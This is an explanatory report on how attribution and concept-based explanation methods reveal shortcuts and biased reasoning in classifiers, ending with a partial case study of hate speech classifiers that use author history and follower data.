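# Using explanations to detect biased reasoning in classifiers, and the problem of contextual features

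## Biased reasoning, context and explanation: the basic ideas

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, chest X-rays into pneumonia and healthy lungs, or social media posts into abusive and acceptable. Most modern classifiers learn their sorting rule from examples and nobody writes the rule down, so engineers can measure how often a classifier is right without knowing how it arrives at its answers. Explanation methods are meant to show how, usually by estimating how much each part of an input contributed to a decision. Researchers and auditors use them, among other things, to look for biased reasoning, since even a classifier that scores well may rely on something that should not matter, such as who wrote a post instead of what the post says.

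### Learning from examples, and what a test score leaves open

Suppose a platform wants to filter out abusive posts. Its staff collect thousands of old posts and label each one "abusive" or "acceptable". A program turns each post into a list of numbers, such as a 1 for every vocabulary word that appears in the post and a 0 for every word that doesn't. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and flags the post if the total passes a threshold. The weights start at arbitrary values. Training means running the examples through the classifier, measuring how far its outputs differ from the labels, adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the difference, and repeating this many times. A neural network has several layers of such weights, which lets the effect of one word depend on the others.

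Training adjusts a classifier only to agree with the labels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from TU Darmstadt, points out that training supplies inputs and labels but doesn't specify why an input belongs to its class. The classifier can therefore use any regularity that separates the labelled examples.

Engineers guard against memorising by setting aside a random part of the examples, the test set, and scoring the trained classifier on it. A high score shows that the learned regularities also hold in new examples from the same source, but not that they are the ones the engineers intended. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right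 or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and testing on pictures with the same layout cannot show which one the network has learned.

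Moderation research ran into the same problem with real data. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, examined a popular collection of about 15,000 tweets with the labels "sexist", "racist" and "neither". Just two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets. By the authors' reckoning, a rule that recognised those two people and did nothing else would reach an F1 score of 87%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged posts that really are abusive, and recall, the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags. A macro-average takes the mean of the F1 scores over the labels.)

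Two published neural classifiers had scored 93% and 94% on this collection. Arango and colleagues first corrected mistakes that had let test data leak into training, which brought the macro-averages down to 73% and 80%. Then they divided the tweets so that no author appeared in both the training and the test set, and the averages fell to 44% and 35%. The comparison is a little loose, because the last pair of figures covers two labels and the earlier ones three. Still, dividing the tweets by author removes any benefit from recognising a writer, and that benefit probably accounted for a good part of the earlier scores. Neither classifier received the authors' names, so any recognition must have come from the wording of the tweets.

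### Clever Hans and predictive strategies

Researchers often compare such classifiers to Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Germany in the early 1900s for tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. In 1904 an official commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans also failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. He had been watching people, who unknowingly tensed up as his taps approached the right number and relaxed when he reached it. More of the usual exhibitions would not have exposed this, because the questioners knew the answers and stood where Hans could see them.

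Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a close parallel when they compared two image classifiers with excellent test scores on a public photo collection. Explanations of individual decisions indicated that one of them, a neural network, relied on the horse and its rider to identify horse photos. The other, an older type of model, relied largely on a source tag that appeared in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse photos. Removing the tag considerably weakened this model's "horse" decisions, and pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the model's answer from "car" to "horse".

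When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped this model's explanations for all the horse photos, they found four patterns: horse and rider, the tag in upright photos, the tag in wide photos, and hurdles and other riding equipment. They call each such pattern a prediction strategy. In this report, a *predictive strategy* is the set of regularities in the input that a trained classifier uses to make decisions. A classifier can use both sound and unsound regularities. For example, the neural network that classified the horse photo recognised aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding around the edges of the picture.

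### Content, context, shortcuts and proxies

A moderation classifier can receive a post along with its author's past posts and a list of the author's followers. Mosca, Wich and Groh (2021) built a similar one for tweets in *Understanding and Interpreting the Impact of User Context in Hate Speech Detection*. Its inputs were the words of the tweet, the vocabulary of all the author's tweets in the dataset, and the author's row in a table of follower links.

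A *content feature* is an input that describes the case being judged, here the words of the post. A *contextual feature* describes the circumstances of the case, such as its author, place, time or background. The author's past posts and followers are contextual features, and so is the grass behind a cow in a photograph. Which features count as content depends on what is being judged. If the platform wanted to judge accounts rather than single posts, the past posts would be content.

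Contextual features often raise accuracy, but the size of the gain depends on how the classifier is tested. Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, gave a classifier up to twenty recent tweets by the author of each tweet it classified. Its F1 score for sexism rose from 70.7 to 81.9 when the training and test data shared authors, but only from 37.8 to 40.8 when they did not. Some of the larger gain may come from the classifier recognizing authors it saw in training, rather than from anything their earlier tweets reveal about a new one.

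A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no sound connection to the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines the term more formally. A correlation is spurious if it links the label to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Some spurious correlations are accidents of sampling, such as the one created by the two users who wrote most of the hateful tweets. Others exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, appear in front of water more often than landbirds do.

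That definition depends on which features are "relevant", which cannot be determined from the data alone. In the survey's example, if the task were to sort birds by habitat, the water would be relevant and the shape of the bird spurious. Moderation has the same ambiguity. Chaudhry and Lease argue that people who write hate speech often do it again, so past posts may predict abuse for reasons that hold beyond one dataset. Whether past posts are a shortcut depends on whether the label means "this post is abusive" or "this author is likely to be abusive".

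*Sensitive attributes* are characteristics of people, such as ethnicity, sex or religion, that call for special care in decisions about them. The course notes *Intro to observational fairness criteria* (Hardt, 2017) give these attributes a separate symbol from a person's other features and warn that they are often unknown, misreported or only inferred. Leaving them out of the input does not remove their influence, because permitted features, called *proxies*, may carry the same information. If the members of a religious community mostly follow one another, a classifier can infer a good deal about an author's religion from a list of followers, even though it has no field for religion. A proxy can also be relevant to the task itself, which makes it harder to judge than a source tag on a photo of a horse.

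### Two meanings of bias

People use the word "bias" in two senses. In the descriptive sense, a classifier has a bias if some feature systematically shifts its decisions. In the normative sense, it has a bias only if the shift is unjustified. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, adopt the descriptive sense and leave open whether any factor they detect is inappropriate. They had language models decide on applications and varied one attribute at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application said the applicant belonged to a minority religion. QwQ-32B selected job candidates for interview 4 percentage points more often when their résumés showed better Spanish. The two effects are almost the same size, but most people would object to a bank that weighs religion, while Spanish may be a legitimate qualification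 for some of the jobs.

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017) defines bias as deviation from a standard and notes that the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. Developers of a system for allocating healthcare might deliberately train it on data that differ from the present population, to avoid preserving an injustice. The resulting statistical bias would keep the system from being morally biased. A model can also be morally biased without being statistically biased. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, describe a university where racism holds back minority students. A model trained on the university's records will predict lower success for these students, and its predictions will match the statistics. *Justice After Identity* (2026) concludes that judgments of bias presuppose a normative baseline.

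An explanation can therefore establish at most the descriptive claim. For example, two hypothetical platforms, Northside and Southside, run the same moderation classifier. Northside has promised its users that it judges each post by its words alone, and it deletes whatever the classifier flags. Southside uses the flags only to choose which posts a human moderator reads first, and its published rules say that past conduct counts. Both platforms get the same explanation for any given post, because an explanation is calculated from the classifier and its inputs. Yet relying on past posts breaks Northside's promise, while it is consistent with Southside's rules. Fazelpour and Danks similarly observe that identical code can be biased at one university and unbiased at another.

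A classifier has a *learned bias* when its decisions systematically depend on a feature that ought not to affect them. The reason it ought not to affect them must come from outside the model. A feature is a *legitimate signal* when its use is justified by what the label is meant to measure and the rules of the setting.

### Comparing outcomes between groups

Bias may also show up in results. A *group outcome test* compares a classifier's decisions or errors between groups of people, and can be run without looking inside the classifier. Suppose a platform takes 1,000 posts from each of two groups of authors and has human readers carefully check the classifier's decisions. The counts below are invented.

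| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive, flagged (true positives) | 160 | 80 |
| Acceptable, flagged (false positives) | 40 | 20 |
| Abusive, not flagged (false negatives) | 40 | 20 |
| Acceptable, not flagged (true negatives) | 760 | 880 |
| All posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Four measures come from these counts:

- The **share flagged** divides all flagged posts by all posts: 20% for group A and 10% for group B.
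- The **false positive rate** divides the false positives by all acceptable posts: 40 of 800, or 5%, against 20 of 900, or 2.2%.
- The **false discovery rate** divides the false positives by all flagged posts: 40 of 200 against 20 of 100, so 20% for both groups.
- **False positives as a share of the whole group** divides them by all posts: 4% against 2%.

Three of these measures have the same numerator, so "4% were false positives" is unclear unless the denominator is given. The measures can also disagree about whether a classifier treats two groups equally. Here, the flags are equally reliable for both groups, but an acceptable post from group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one from group B. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined a welfare model in Amsterdam, also notes that the choice of measure can decide whether a model counts as fair. Lecture notes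 from Carnegie Mellon University list equal shares flagged and equal false positive rates as separate criteria of fairness.

The conflict in the table is a matter of arithmetic. Write *p* for the proportion of a group's posts that are abusive, *r* for recall and *d* for the false discovery rate. Then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) × *r*.

Both groups have recall *r* = 0.8 and false discovery rate *d* = 0.2, but *p* is 0.2 in group A and 0.1 in group B, so their false positive rates must differ. Whenever *p* differs between groups, a classifier that flags some acceptable posts cannot equalise recall, the false discovery rate and the false positive rate at once.

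Each of these error measures treats the human labels as the truth, and Hardt cautions that a recorded outcome is often a poor stand-in for what one wants to know. If the readers who checked the posts were harsher on group A, the table would not show it. A gap between groups also doesn't reveal its own cause. The higher share flagged in group A could come from the followers, from phrases common in that group, or from a real difference in what its members post. To find out which, one has to ask what the classifier uses, and explanations can help answer that.

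### From an explanation to a finding of bias

Suppose the classifier has flagged an acceptable post, and an explanation method identifies the author's followers as the feature that contributed most to the decision. We need to answer three questions before we can infer bias from this result.

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it shows what the model uses. Not all explanations are faithful, and a method may attribute to followers an influence that came from the words. Even a faithful explanation achieves little if the auditor overlooks the one bar in the chart that matters, or reads it as harmless. An auditor who correctly concludes that the classifier relies on followers may still have to argue, from the platform's rules and the intended meaning of "abusive", that it should not.

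## How explanations of a classifier are computed

An explanation that ranks an author's followers above the words of a post is usually based on *attributions*, numbers that express how much each input feature contributed to a single prediction. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that 26 explanation methods follow the same three steps. They remove features from the input, observe how some aspect of the model's behaviour changes, and summarize the changes as a measure of each feature's influence. The methods carry out these steps differently, so two charts that look alike may measure different things.

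In the formulas below, *f*(*x*) is the score the classifier gives to the input *x*, such as its estimated probability that a post is abusive, and *x*ᵢ is the value of feature *i*.

### Removing a feature or changing it slightly

*Occlusion* is the simplest method. One blanks out a single feature, runs the classifier again and subtracts the new score from the old one:

occlusionᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without feature *i*).

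*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) describes the version for text, which sets a word's *embedding* (the list of numbers that represents the word inside a neural network) to zero. The result shows how far the score would fall if that feature alone were missing. This measure can mislead when features duplicate each other. If a post contains two insults and either would be enough for a flag, removing them one at a time changes nothing, so both receive an attribution of zero.

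The *gradient*, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes when feature *i* changes by a tiny amount. It measures sensitivity, which is not quite the same as contribution, since the score may be very sensitive to a feature that has done little to produce it. *Input-times-gradient* therefore multiplies the gradient by the feature's value:

*x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ.

For a classifier that only adds up weighted features, this product is the feature's weight times its value, which is exactly what the feature adds to the total. In a neural network, the slope varies with the input, so the slope at any one input can be unrepresentative. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single feature, *x*. The score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for any larger value. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so both gradient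 methods give no credit to the only feature. The same misleading zeros could occur when a moderation classifier's score for a post is already close to its minimum or maximum.

### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, *integrated gradients*, collects the slopes along a straight line from a neutral starting point, the *baseline* *x*′, to the actual input:

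IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ] d*α*.

The integral is the average slope along the line, and the first factor is how far the feature has moved. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole rise in the score. In general the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called *completeness*. In practice the method takes 20 to 300 runs of the network. The path need not be straight, but other paths give different attributions, and according to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) they may fail to treat interchangeable features equally.

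*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, starts from the score and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron *j* holds some relevance *R*ⱼ and distributes it among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions *z*ᵢⱼ:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. Repeating this layer by layer gives a number for every pixel or word, and the total remains equal to the classifier's score. Sundararajan and colleagues object that, because LRP depends on how a particular network computes its output, two networks with identical outputs for every input can receive different attributions. This is a drawback for an auditor who only cares about which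 decisions the classifier makes.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed a method that needs no access to the inside of a classifier, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one input. For a post it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the post, each with a random selection of its words missing.
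2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple model that predicts the recorded scores from which words are present, using no more than a chosen number of words.

The simple model *g* is a weighted sum, and its weights are the explanation. Fitting means making the following total as small as possible:

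Σ *π*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]².

Here *z* is a copy, *z*′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which words the copy contains, and *π*(*z*) is the copy's weight. An auditor learns which short list of words best reproduces the classifier's behaviour on variations of this post. For images, the features are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which LIME greys out instead of deleting.

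Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. For one message, the explanation listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. When the researchers removed the message headers, the classifier relied instead on the names of people who posted often.

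### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised the *Shapley value* in 1953 to divide the joint winnings of a group of players. Applied to a classifier, it averages a feature's added contribution over all the orders in which one could reveal the features. Suppose a moderation classifier uses only the text of a post, *T*, and the author's history, *H*. For one post, the expected scores (invented for this example) are:

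| What is known | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| *T* only | 0.50 |
| *H* only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 |

If the text (*T*) comes first, it raises the expected score from 0.20 to 0.50, and the history (*H*) then adds another 0.30. If the history comes first, it adds 0.20, and the text then adds 0.40. So *T* receives the average of 0.30 and 0.40, which is 0.35, and *H* receives the average of 0.30 and 0.20, which is 0.25. These add up to the total rise of 0.60.

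The text alone adds 0.30 and the history alone adds 0.20, so 0.10 of the rise appears only when both are present. The Shapley value splits this 0.10 evenly, giving 0.35 to the text and 0.25 to the history, so part of the history's 0.25 depends on what the post said. Occlusion would give 0.40 to the text and 0.30 to the history, a total of 0.70, because it counts the shared 0.10 twice.

With *d* features, the general formula is

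*φ*ᵢ = Σ [*s*! (*d* − *s* − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that doesn't contain *i*. Here *s* is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only those features are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* in a random order. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets zero, and when games are combined, their shares combine in the same way.

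Twenty features already require about a million sets, so practical methods approximate. One can sample random orders, or use the procedure that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) under the name Kernel SHAP. It fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, but gives a copy with *k* of the *d* features present the weight

(*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*)],

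where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features out of *d*. The fit must also match the scores with no features and with all features known. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights make the fitted model reproduce the Shapley values exactly if one uses every possible copy. Their name for the general approach, SHAP, now covers a family of methods. Mosca (2020), in *Explainability of Hate Speech Detection Models*, compared the main techniques for text classifiers and recommended this family.

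The four conditions don't make the Shapley value the only reasonable way to divide a score among features. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two features, which are both 0 at the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the input. Integrated gradients assign the entire score of 1 to the smaller feature, because the larger one never limits the score. Shapley values assign half to each, because raising either feature alone leaves the score at 0. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one over the other somewhat subjective.

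### What it means for a feature to be absent

Most classifiers require a value for every input, so an explanation method can't leave out the author's history without putting something in its place. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three options. The method can insert a fixed value, such as an empty history. It can draw histories from a collection of *reference data*, regardless of the post's text, and average the resulting scores. Or it can draw only from cases that match the post in the features already known. The last two options agree only if the features are independent of one another. The starting score depends on the same choice. *The Explanation Game* (2019) mentions both the model's average output and its output for an empty text as possible starting scores.

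The choice of reference data can make a feature disappear from an explanation. Suppose the reference data for the history in the example above came from a broad range of authors, and were then replaced with data from authors who have the same history as this one. Revealing the history would no longer change the expected score, which would be 0.40 before the text is known and 0.80 afterwards, so the text would receive 0.40 and the history 0. The classifier, the post and the final score would be unchanged and the calculation would still be correct, but it would now explain why this post scored higher than other posts by authors with the same history. An auditor who wanted to know whether the author's history affected the score would get the wrong impression that it did not.

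*Do Not Explain Without Context* (Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues, 2021) shows, using models trained on real data, that the explanation of a prediction can change with the comparison group. One example is a credit model's prediction for an applicant who had defaulted. Compared with all applicants, or with those who had repaid, monthly income was the most important feature. Compared with other defaulters, income mattered less, late payments and the use of revolving credit became more prominent, and the attribution for revolving credit changed sign. In a model that estimated footballers' market value, a goalkeeper's reflexes had a large positive attribution when he was compared with all players, a smaller positive one when he was compared with other goalkeepers, and a negative one when he was compared with the most valuable goalkeepers.

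Someone could deliberately distort an explanation by altering the reference data. Woźnica and colleagues did this for a model that predicts heart disease. They altered the data behind a *partial dependence plot*, a curve of the average prediction as one feature varies. A clear upward trend vanished from the plot, although each feature's distribution stayed almost the same. An auditor therefore needs to know which reference data a company used, and should preferably choose the data independently.

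### From single explanations to predictive strategies

A few individual explanations are weak evidence about a classifier as a whole. Zhou and colleagues examined a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. In one review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48. Only 3.1% of even more positive words, such as "flawless", scored at least that high in the rest of the data, though it would be natural to expect them to. A rule that held 90% of the time had to allow any value from −0.01 to 1, which is hardly informative.

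Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues earlier developed *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, to sort large numbers of image explanations into groups. It revealed the four patterns behind the "horse" decisions, including the reliance on a photographer's source tag. SpRAy first computes an LRP heatmap for every image of interest and shrinks the heatmaps to a common size. It then measures how similar they are and applies *spectral clustering*, which treats similar heatmaps as linked and looks for groups with few links between them. This calculation yields a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump between two neighbouring ones indicates that the groups are well separated. Finally, a person looks at examples from each group and works out what they have in common.

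Grouping heatmaps instead of photos is important because two photos with the same source tag may otherwise look nothing alike. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found the tag by inspecting individual heatmaps. But they had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing that the neural network used the padding at the edges of aeroplane photos. They noticed this only after using SpRAy, and changing the padding then had a strong effect on the network's output. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives a small controlled example using handwritten digits, in which half the zeros were red and every other image was white. SpRAy split the zeros into two clusters, one in which the classifier relied on colour and one in which it relied on shape.

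Researchers often draw such results as a map with one point per image. Algorithms such as t-SNE and UMAP place the points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close, and *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses them to display an intermediate result of the SpRAy calculation. The same algorithms can map a network's *internal representations*, the lists of numbers that its hidden layers compute for each input. This shows which inputs the network treats as similar, whereas a map of explanations shows which decisions have similar grounds. Mosca mapped the internal representations of a hate speech classifier. An auditor can colour the points on such a map by an attribute, such as the author's group, to see whether the network places posts from one group together.

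### Testing for a concept

Pixels and single words are often too small to express what an auditor suspects. *Testing with concept activation vectors*, or TCAV, makes it possible to ask about "female" or "striped" directly. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start from a set of pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures. They run both through the network, record the activations in one layer, and train a simple linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The direction at right angles to its dividing boundary is the concept vector *v*. For a picture *x* and a class such as "zebra", the sensitivity to the concept is

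*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*,

where *a*(*x*) is the layer's activations and *h* is the network's score for the class as a function of them. *S*(*x*) is positive if a small step in the direction of the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of all pictures in the class for which this is the case.

Any set of pictures yields a vector, even a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, they found that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. An auditor of a moderation classifier could collect posts in a particular dialect and test whether moving along the resulting vector raises the "abusive" score. However, the TCAV score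 counts only the direction of the effect, not its size. A concept that raises the "abusive" score of every post by a trivial amount gets the maximum TCAV score of 1, so a high TCAV score doesn't mean the concept changes many decisions.

### Extending the methods to large pretrained models

Many classifiers today are a thin layer on top of a *foundation model*, a large network that its developers trained on broad data for no particular task. The foundation model turns an input into a representation, and the classifier learns to sort the representations. A shortcut may then be in place before anyone has labelled a single example. Since there may be no decision to explain at that stage, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, explained similarity. Their method, BiLRP, takes two images and works out which pairs of regions make their representations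 alike. If Φₖ(*x*) is the *k*-th number in the representation of *x*, the explanation is

Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(*x*)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(*x*′)),

where ⊗ multiplies each region's relevance in one image by each region's relevance in the other. The result looks like two pictures side by side with lines between the matching parts.

Researchers applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, and trained a classifier on the model's representations to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6% (the average of its accuracy on scans with and without the disease). But the data came from two collections, and in the more varied one, the classifier wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the scans without the disease. This rate is imprecise because it is based on only 25 scans. The likely cause was visible in BiLRP's explanations of pairs of COVID-19 scans, where the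 lines connected written annotations on the images. Researchers could find this without knowing which collection a scan came from, although someone still had to recognise that the highlighted marks were irrelevant.

Kauffmann and colleagues also found that CLIP, a general model that learned to match images with captions, compared photos of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When they pasted the logo onto every truck photo, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the internal features that responded most strongly to text restored it to 85.0%, which is good evidence that the explanation had identified a real dependence. They attribute such shortcuts more to the way the models learn than to flaws in the data, because reading text helps match images with captions. A moderation team that builds on a pretrained model could inherit such a shortcut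 even if its own labelled posts contain no trace of it.

For large language models, researchers have turned to *sparse autoencoders* to look for concepts without a predefined list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs the activations of one layer of the language model from a larger set of units, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers read the texts that activate each unit and give it a name, such as "gender" or "profession". In principle, an auditor could discover a bias that nobody had thought to test for. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, caution that the units depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. They cite a unit for refusing requests, which researchers had found in chat data but which did not carry over to ordinary web text.

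A neuron's name can also be ambiguous. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model run on texts in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that leads the model to choose masculine words is active on all of these texts. The neuron may stand for "male" and only pass on the person's gender, or it may stand for "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from a profession, which may be a bias. These texts cannot show which, so an auditor would need some about female doctors or about men with other jobs.

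### What an auditor sees, and what stays hidden

| Method | Typical output | A bias it cannot display |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, Shapley values | A bar for each feature, or coloured words | One that depends on something no listed feature represents |
| LIME | A short list of words or image patches | One spread thinly over hundreds of words |
| Gradients, integrated gradients, LRP | A heatmap laid over the image | One that depends on a property of the highlighted area, such as its colour |
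| SpRAy | A few groups of similar heatmaps | One that highlights the same places as a sound strategy |
| Map of representations | A cloud of points, one per input | Whether decisions use what separates the points |
| TCAV | A score from 0 to 1 for each concept | One that involves a concept nobody tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of units with the texts that activate them | One that involves a concept for which it found no unit |

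A heatmap shows where in an image the evidence lies, but not which property of that region matters. If a hiring classifier's heatmap highlights an applicant's face, the relevant property could be skin colour, age, a smile or the lighting. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The brown tint covers the whole picture, so no selection of patches can represent it.

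Relations between objects cause a similar difficulty. Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024), in *Position paper*, point out that a stethoscope near a person may indicate a doctor or a patient, depending on how the person and stethoscope are positioned. A heatmap would highlight both in either case.

Explanations are sometimes more informative when relevance is assigned to features other than pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a model that detects defects in manufactured goods. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the defects, but also some background, for no clear reason. They then added a step that converts each image into patterns of coarse and fine detail and back again, which lets LRP assign relevance to the patterns without changing the prediction. The background contributions came mainly from very fine detail. When the images were shrunk with a smoother method, which removes such detail, the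 share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%.

Text attributions have the same weakness when a bias concerns the author. If a classifier recognises prolific writers by their wording, as those Arango and colleagues examined may have done, a bar chart of its attributions would list words, many of them harmless, but not the author.

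## A case study: hate speech classifiers that know who is writing

A chart of attributions can show the author's influence if the author is a separate input to the classifier. Mosca and colleagues built such a classifier for tweets and another that uses only the text, then compared the two using Shapley values and maps of their internal representations. Earlier studies had added author information to hate speech classifiers but compared little besides the scores. Mosca and colleagues' study is small, and its evidence doesn't fully support some of its conclusions, but it clearly shows how the same input can raise accuracy and introduce bias.

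### Two models and two collections of tweets

The *text model* receives a tweet as 5,000 ones and zeros, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. These pass through a hidden layer of 50 units, and an output layer turns the result into probabilities for three labels. The *social model* also receives the author's vocabulary, as another 5,000 ones and zeros, and the author's row in the follower table. That row has a 1 for each user who follows the author or whom the author follows. The tweet, the vocabulary and the follower row each pass through their own layer of 100 units. The network then joins the results and sends them through a layer of 50 units, as in the text model.

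Mosca and colleagues trained both models on two public datasets. The first, from Waseem and Hovy's *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016), has 3,383 sexist tweets, 1,972 racist ones and 11,559 that are neither. (Mosca and colleagues swap the sexism and racism counts.) This is also the dataset in which Arango and colleagues found that two users wrote most of the hateful tweets. The second, the Davidson data, has about 25,000 tweets, of which 1,430 are labelled "hate", 19,190 "offensive" and 4,163 "neither".

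The researchers trained on a random 60% of the tweets, tested on 20%, and averaged the results over five such splits. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Collection and label | Text model | Social model |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem: racism | 0.711 | 0.735 |
| Waseem: sexism | 0.703 | 0.832 |
| Waseem: neither | 0.881 | 0.907 |
| **Waseem: overall** | 0.829 | 0.872 |
| Davidson: hate | 0.154 | 0.347 |
| Davidson: offensive | 0.939 | 0.939 |
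| Davidson: neither | 0.809 | 0.815 |
| **Davidson: overall** | 0.876 | 0.886 |

The overall gain on the Davidson data is only 0.010, because the improvement is almost entirely in the rare "hate" label. The follower table was also sparse. In the Waseem data, 927 of the 2,024 authors had no link to any other author in the collection, and in the Davidson data 3,393 of 6,725 had none.

### What the explanations showed

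Mosca and colleagues calculated a Shapley value for each word of a tweet and treated the author's vocabulary and the follower row as one feature each. For example, one tweet in the Waseem data called the actress Patricia Arquette a dummy and was labelled sexist, and the author's vocabulary contributed heavily to the social model's correct classification.

They also mapped the models' hidden layers with t-SNE. The text model's map was one large cloud, whereas the social model's map had several clusters, some made up almost entirely of tweets with one label. The part of the network that processes the author's vocabulary produced the clearest separation, with the racist tweets confined to a single cluster. Mosca and colleagues took this as a sign that the model groups users by behaviour. The follower map showed a similar but weaker pattern, which they thought partly fitted the idea that racist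 users tend to associate with one another.

A simpler explanation is that the cluster of racist tweets may be little more than one person's output. Arango and colleagues found that a single user wrote 96% of the racist tweets in their copy of the Waseem data. All tweets by one author have the same vocabulary input and the same follower row, so those parts of the network compute identical numbers for them, and the map tends to put them together. The Davidson data also fit this explanation, because a typical author there has only a few tweets and the maps showed no separate clusters.

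The researchers then wrote two tweets of their own. The text model gave "muslims are the worst, together with their god" a 75% probability of being racist, but "black people are the worst, together with their slang" only 24%. In the explanations, the word "muslims" had a large Shapley value, while no word in the anti-Black tweet had much effect.

The training data probably explain much of this difference. Waseem and Hovy list "islam", "muslims" and "muslim" as the three most frequent words in the racist tweets, and note that many of these tweets concern Islam or Judaism. The text model therefore had many opportunities to associate "muslims" with racism. One pair of sentences isn't enough to measure the resulting bias, though, especially since they also differ in their last word.

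The social model classified the anti-Black tweet correctly, giving it a 55% probability of being racist. Mosca and colleagues suggest that using more than the text may reduce this kind of bias. But the social model needs some author's data to run, and they don't report whose data they used for this test. Their next experiment showed that changing the author can shift the probability by more than the gap between 24% and 55%.

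### Changing only the author

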